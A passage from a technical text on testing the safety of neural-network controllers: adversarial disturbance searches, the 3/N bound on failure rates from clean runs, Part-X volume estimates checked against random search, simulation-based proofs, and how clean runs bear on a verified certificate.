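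In a simulated test, this opponent could push a four-legged robot with 36 state variables anywhere on its body, in any direction, with a force of up to 50 newtons. A trial counted as a failure if any monitored corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. A conventional path-following controller stayed safe in 16% of the trials. Adding a neural safety filter that takes over at the last moment raised this to 38%. With the new neural filter, which uses a learned barrier function to adjust commands earlier, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials.

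The opponent clearly found weaknesses in the first two systems, but it is unclear how much its training helped, because Oh and colleagues don't report a test with random pushes of the same strength. There is also reason for caution about the perfect score. The new filter uses the same disturbance network to predict the worst push before it chooses a command, so it was tested against an opponent whose moves it could predict. An opponent trained separately against the finished filter would be a harder test.

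One test used a pendulum with two state variables. For each of three filters, it computed the worst disturbance on a grid after the filter was finished, then started 20 runs near the edge of the filter's claimed safe set. All the runs stayed safe.

For larger systems, a learned opponent may be far from the worst possible. Training improves it by small changes, so it may settle on pushing the robot to the left even if a very different pattern of pushes would be more effective. It also adapts to the controllers it was trained against. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) notes that a disturbance policy trained against one control policy may not be the worst for the same policy with a safety filter added. The paper addresses this by training the opponent further against a varied family of controllers, but warns that theoretical guarantees don't automatically extend to learned policies.

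A genuine fall under permitted pushes refutes the safety claim, no matter how the pushes were chosen, so an imperfect opponent matters only when the robot stays upright.

### Disturbances outside the stated bounds

All these methods search only the disturbances the engineer has described. In the first example, a correct certificate would guarantee that |x| never exceeds 1 under any disturbance of at most 0.1, but a constant push of 0.12 takes x past 1 at step 18. The certificate would still be true, because it doesn't cover pushes of that size, but the machine would have left the region its designers considered safe.

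A violation doesn't refute a certificate if it was caused by a disturbance the certificate never covered. Stress testing often draws disturbances from a normal distribution, as Warner and colleagues did, and these can be arbitrarily large. Before using such a run against a worst-case certificate, the engineer has to check that every disturbance in it lies within the certificate's bounds. If they all do, the violation refutes the certificate even if the sequence had a probability of one in 10⁵⁷, because the certificate makes a claim about every allowed sequence.

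Bounds on the size of a disturbance also don't cover kinds of disturbance that the model leaves out. The opponent in the robot tests could push the body, but it couldn't make the floor slippery or delay a sensor reading. To test those, an engineer has to add them to the simulator and search again.

Logs from the real machine can show that a stated bound is wrong. In the first example, if x goes from 0.50 to 0.57 in one step and the plant model is right, the disturbance must have been 0.57 − 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.12. If each reading is accurate to 0.001, the error is at most 0.0019, so the disturbance was certainly above 0.1. This check can catch the wrong bound while x is still far from any limit, and it doesn't require the rare sequence that would make the system fail.

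## What do many clean runs establish?

If a falsifier runs 1,500 simulations without finding a violation, what we can conclude about untested runs depends on how it chose the 1,500. If it drew them independently at random, they bound how often the system fails. If we also know how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate, the runs may even amount to a proof. Most falsifiers search adaptively, though, and their clean runs usually give no such bound.

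### Three divided by the number of runs

Suppose that each run draws its starting state and disturbances independently from a fixed distribution, and fails with an unknown probability p. The chance that N runs are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). This drops below 5% once pN exceeds 3 (more exactly 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). After N clean runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

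p ≤ 3/N.

For 1,500 runs, the bound is 0.2%. The 95% confidence level means that if p were above 0.2%, fewer than one in 20 such test series would come out clean. The probability that p is below 0.2% also depends on what we believed before the test, so it may not be 95%.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many clean runs, because the 3 in the bound 3/n becomes 6.9. Lowering the bound on the failure probability p takes proportionally more runs. At 95% confidence, a bound of one in a billion requires three billion clean runs, which would take about 95 years on a real pendulum at one second per run.

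Butler and Finelli (1993) made this point about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Life-critical systems are often expected to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/N rule, showing this takes three billion hours of clean operation, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. They also rejected a popular workaround, running several independently written programs and letting them vote. The reliability calculation for such a system relies on the assumption that the programs fail independently, and testing that assumption takes just as long.

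A thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion hours in about four months. But the resulting bound on the failure rate would apply to the simulator, and the real machine might differ from it far more often than once in a billion hours.

The rule also applies to checking certificate conditions at random states instead of simulating runs. At a million states a second, checking three billion takes 50 minutes. If none fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the conditions fail on at most a billionth of the region's volume, but this doesn't prove that they hold everywhere in it.

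### What the bound assumes

The probability p depends on the distribution that the tester chose. If 1,500 runs of the benchmark pendulum start at random points in its starting rectangle and all are clean, every start in a patch covering 0.2% of the rectangle, about 0.008 radians by 0.009 radians per second, could still fail. If the pendulum in the factory always starts from rest against a mechanical stop, and that starting state lies in the patch, it will fail every time. The bound also doesn't limit the worst case. A billion steps of random pushes would probably not expose the faulty certificate that 22 pushes in the same direction refute.

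The runs must also be independent, and a run with 1,500 logged states counts as only one run. Selection can also undermine the bound. If engineers train 100 controllers that each fail in 0.2% of runs, and test each one 1,500 times, about five will have a clean record by luck. Quoting the record of one of those five would be misleading. A fresh series of runs on the chosen controller would solve this, and engineers need a fresh series after every retraining anyway.

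An adaptive falsifier breaks the assumption in a different way, because it picks each input based on earlier results. A search that has narrowed to one small region may spend its last thousand simulations on nearly identical inputs. All of those runs could be clean even if half of all inputs fail. Importance sampling avoids this problem because its weights correct for how it chooses runs, but most falsifiers don't keep such weights.

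A good search can find violations that random runs have almost no chance of finding. In the 2026 falsification competition, random search tried 15,000 inputs on the car-speed requirement, AT1, without finding a violation. By the 3/N rule, at most 0.02% of inputs violate it. That bound may well be correct, but several tools found a violation in only about 30 simulations. A clean record from such a tool would be better evidence that no violation exists, but nobody can quantify that evidence. An engineer who wants both a numerical bound and a good search can reserve 500 of the 1,500 simulations for independent random inputs, which gives a bound of 0.6% if they are all clean, and use the rest for the search.

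### Estimating how much of the input space fails

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) uses an adaptive search to estimate the falsification volume, which is the share of the input space that violates the requirement.

Part-X starts with the whole space as one box and simulates a few dozen inputs in it, some spread out and some chosen because they look likely to fail. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model also used in Bayesian optimisation, to the robustness values. It labels the box "satisfying" if even the pessimistic predictions are positive throughout, and "violating" if even the optimistic ones are negative throughout. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half. Part-X still simulates some inputs in labelled boxes, and withdraws a label that no longer fits.

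The method's bound on the volume it mislabels requires the robustness value to be piecewise smooth and the Gaussian process to describe it well. A model fitted to 40 positive values can predict positive values everywhere with high confidence and miss a narrow dip between them.

Part-X works well when there are few inputs. Pedrielli and colleagues tested it on a simulated F-16 whose (non-neural) controller has to pull out of a dive. They varied only the three starting angles. From 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of starting angles lead to a crash, and random sampling gave 0.0679%. From 2,338.4 feet, none of 250,000 random runs crashed, but Part-X found a crash in 4 of its 50 repetitions, each with 5,000 runs. In the worst crash, the aircraft ended up half an inch below ground level. Part-X's estimate of 0.0003% is consistent with the random result, since the 3/N bound for 250,000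 clean runs is 0.0012%.

No run from 2,350 feet crashed, and the lowest aircraft cleared the ground by nearly 12 feet. Part-X gave an interval from zero to about five in 100 million. Pedrielli and colleagues call this result inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. From 2,400 feet, the estimate was exactly zero.

### Part-X in the competition

The 2025 and 2026 competition reports both print the same table of Part-X intervals, and Khandait and colleagues do not analyse it in depth. Random search ran on many of the same requirements, and the share of its inputs that fail gives an independent estimate of the falsification volume against which to check the intervals. The table below covers the fixed input format, in which all tools search the same kind of signal. The last column is the number of simulations divided by the number of violations.

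| Requirement | Part-X trials with a violation | Part-X interval (95%) | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second gear held for 2.5 s (AT52) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1 in 74 |
| All four gaps between cars (CCx) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Gap between last two cars (CC4) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | none in 15,000 |
| Car speed (AT1) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.06% | none in 15,000 |
| Magnet with neural controller (NN) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 14% | 1 in 277 |
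| Speed at low engine revs (AT6b) | 10 of 10 | 3% to 20% | 1 in 472 |
| Last gap reaches 15 in time (CC2) | 10 of 10 | 23% to 100% | 1 in 12 |

The estimate in the first row can't be right. Part-X found violations of AT52 in every trial, after 67 simulations on average, but then reported with 95% confidence that the violating volume is zero. Random search puts it at more than 1%. The CCx results contain the same contradiction. For CC4, Part-X found no violations, but ForeSee found them in eight trials out of ten, and in 2025 Khandait and colleagues listed ten out of ten for FReaK, so the true volume isn't zero, though it is probably tiny.

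The last two rows are wrong in the other direction. If at least 23% of inputs violated CC2, random search would need about four attempts per violation, not twelve. For AT6b, even the lower end of the interval is about 16 times the random estimate.

A possible explanation is that Pedrielli and colleagues compute their intervals by repeating the whole analysis and measuring how much the estimate varies between repetitions. If the competition intervals work the same way, they leave out any error that all the repetitions share. For example, if ten repetitions all wrongly label the whole space "satisfying", their estimates don't vary and the interval runs from zero to zero. The overestimates may arise because Part-X can count an input as violating when the model's pessimistic prediction for it is negative, so a very uncertain model produces a large volume.

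Uncertainty is hard to avoid with so many inputs. The five-car model takes 40 inputs, 20 for the throttle and 20 for the brake. Halving the range of each input once would create about a trillion boxes, and Part-X's 2,000 simulations could sample only a tiny fraction of them.

The competition's F-16 entry is weaker evidence of a failure, though the failure looks even starker. Part-X found no violation and reported an upper bound of zero. The Bayesian optimiser in the same toolbox found violations in all ten trials, after 123 simulations on average, and in 2025 FReaK needed one simulation per trial. However, the reports don't give the starting altitude, and in Pedrielli and colleagues' tests the correct answer changed between 2,300 and 2,400 feet. Part-X may have run from a higher altitude than the other tools. Apparently nobody has run random search on this benchmark, so it can't settle the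 matter.

An engineer using a Part-X interval should therefore compare it with a few thousand independent random runs. Such runs would have exposed the errors for AT52, AT6b and CC2, but not the one for CC4.

### When runs add up to a proof

Clean runs can prove safety if we know how fast trajectories separate. Suppose two runs starting a distance d apart are never more than G·d apart during the period being checked. If a simulated run stays at least m from the unsafe set, every run starting less than m/G from its starting state is also safe. Each simulation covers a small box of starting states, and the proof is complete once the boxes cover all the starting states.

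For the simplified pendulum, one run is enough. The difference between two of its trajectories obeys the same equations as the pendulum itself, so the distance between them never grows, and G is 1. A run that starts upright and motionless stays there, so it is trivial to simulate, and it is always 2.5 away from the unsafe set. The other starting states are at most 1 away from this one. Because G is 1, their trajectories stay within that distance of it, which proves they are all safe without simulating them.

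When trajectories diverge, the number of runs needed grows quickly. If G is e⁵, or about 148, and every run keeps a margin of 0.1, each run covers starting states up to 0.1/148 = 0.00067 away in each direction. That is a width of 0.00135, so covering a range of length 1 takes about 742 runs. Covering the same range in two state variables takes about 550,000 runs, and in four it takes about 3 × 10¹¹. G usually grows exponentially with time, so doubling the length of the runs would square it, and four variables would then take more than 10²⁰ runs.

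C2E2, a tool from the University of Illinois, reduces the number of runs by starting with large boxes. It simulates from the centre of each box and computes a tube around that run containing every trajectory that starts in the box. If the tube stays clear of the unsafe set, the box needs no more runs. If the tube only partly overlaps the unsafe set, C2E2 splits the box. It also computes the growth separately along each run, since trajectories may diverge in one part of the state space and converge in another. Reducing G from e⁵ to e² would cut the 3 × 10¹¹ runs to about two million. *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Althoff and colleagues) reports that C2E2 took part in 2018 and 2020, in the categories for linear and nonlinear systems but not the one for neural controllers.

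A neural controller makes G harder to bound, because the bound has to account for how steeply the network's output can change. Simple methods multiply the largest possible slopes of all the layers, and the product can be much larger than any slope the network has. This overestimate goes into the exponent of G. The tube must also include the extra spread between runs caused by disturbances and by numerical error in the simulation.

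DryVR, a related tool, handles systems whose equations are unavailable by simulating pairs of runs and estimating how fast they separate, so the result is again statistical. If 1,500 random pairs all separate by less than a proposed bound G, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.2% of pairs exceed it. Those exceptions could be the pairs in which one run fails and the other doesn't.

### A docking spacecraft with clean simulations

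The spacecraft-docking benchmark still has no proof, although its simulations look correct. A network with two layers of 256 units sets the thrust once a second. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target. The spacecraft starts with each of its two position coordinates between 70 and 106 and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28.

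In 2026, CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. They describe the plant and controller as relatively simple. JuliaReach did prove the requirement when both velocity components started between −0.14 and 0.14, which is a quarter of the original starting set.

The full set is probably harder because some of its starting states are close to the speed limit. At the closest and fastest corner, the spacecraft is 99 from the target and moves at 0.396, which is 0.007 below the limit of 0.403. If it heads straight for the target from there without thrust, it breaks the limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls as the distance shrinks. An enclosure only slightly too large would therefore touch the unsafe set even if the network brakes correctly. With the halved velocities, the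 smallest starting margin is 0.205, nearly 30 times as large.

Random simulations rarely start near that corner. Suppose the controller fails only when each of the four variables is within 5% of its range from the corner. A random start would land there once in 160,000 attempts on average, so 1,500 simulations would have a 99% chance of all being clean. Engineers can improve the check by starting runs in the corner, but this wouldn't cover failures that develop later from other starts.

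An "unknown" result is not evidence that the simulations are misleading. JuliaReach also failed to verify the quadrotor benchmark, where simulations looked correct, but CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified it. The docking controller may well be safe too, but nobody has proved it for the full starting set.

### Clean runs on top of a certificate

When a verifier has already accepted a certificate, the runs don't have to establish safety by themselves. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the certificate is right and the system never fails. In the other 10% of cases, it fails with some unknown probability p per run. The chance that N runs are clean and the next one fails is then

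0.1 · p(1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that a system never fails, and a 0.1 probability that it fails independently on each run with probability p. The probability that N runs are clean and the next one fails is then 0.1p(1 − p)^N. This is largest when p is about 1/N, where it equals roughly 0.1/(eN). The probability that N runs are clean is at least 0.9, because a system that never fails always produces clean runs. Dividing the first probability by the second shows that after N clean runs, the next one fails with a probability of at most 0.041/N. For 1,500 runs, this bound is about 1 in 37,000, whatever p is.

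Before any runs, the chance of failure could have been as high as 10%, if a false certificate meant certain failure. Clean runs rule out a high p, and trust in the certificate reduces how much a low p adds to the chance of failure. Getting that chance down to one in a billion takes about 41 million clean runs instead of three billion, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is based on a probability and the second on a confidence bound.

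The 90% must be based on evidence such as the verifier's record on problems with known answers. Clean runs barely change the 90% if the remaining doubt is about rare failures. If p would be one in a million with a false certificate, 1,500 clean runs are almost as likely as with a true one, and they raise the 90% by less than 0.02 percentage points.

The main objection to counting clean runs as support for a certificate is that the runs might have been clean even if the certificate were false. If the chance of that was 10%, clean runs raise an engineer's confidence in the certificate from 90% to 98.9%, but if it was 99%, they raise it only to 90.1%. The 99% figure is often more realistic for a false certificate that has got past a verifier. The learner's samples and any gradient attack have already missed the error, so more runs from the same distribution mostly repeat a test that the certificate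 has passed.

If a system is safe, every run checked only against the safety requirement will be clean, whether or not its certificate is valid. Clean runs of such a system therefore shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the certificate.

The objection is much weaker for errors that neither the learner nor the verifier could have noticed, such as a wrong mass or a missing sample-and-hold in the model. A large error of this kind often affects most runs, so even ten clean runs on the real machine would be strong evidence that the model has no such error.
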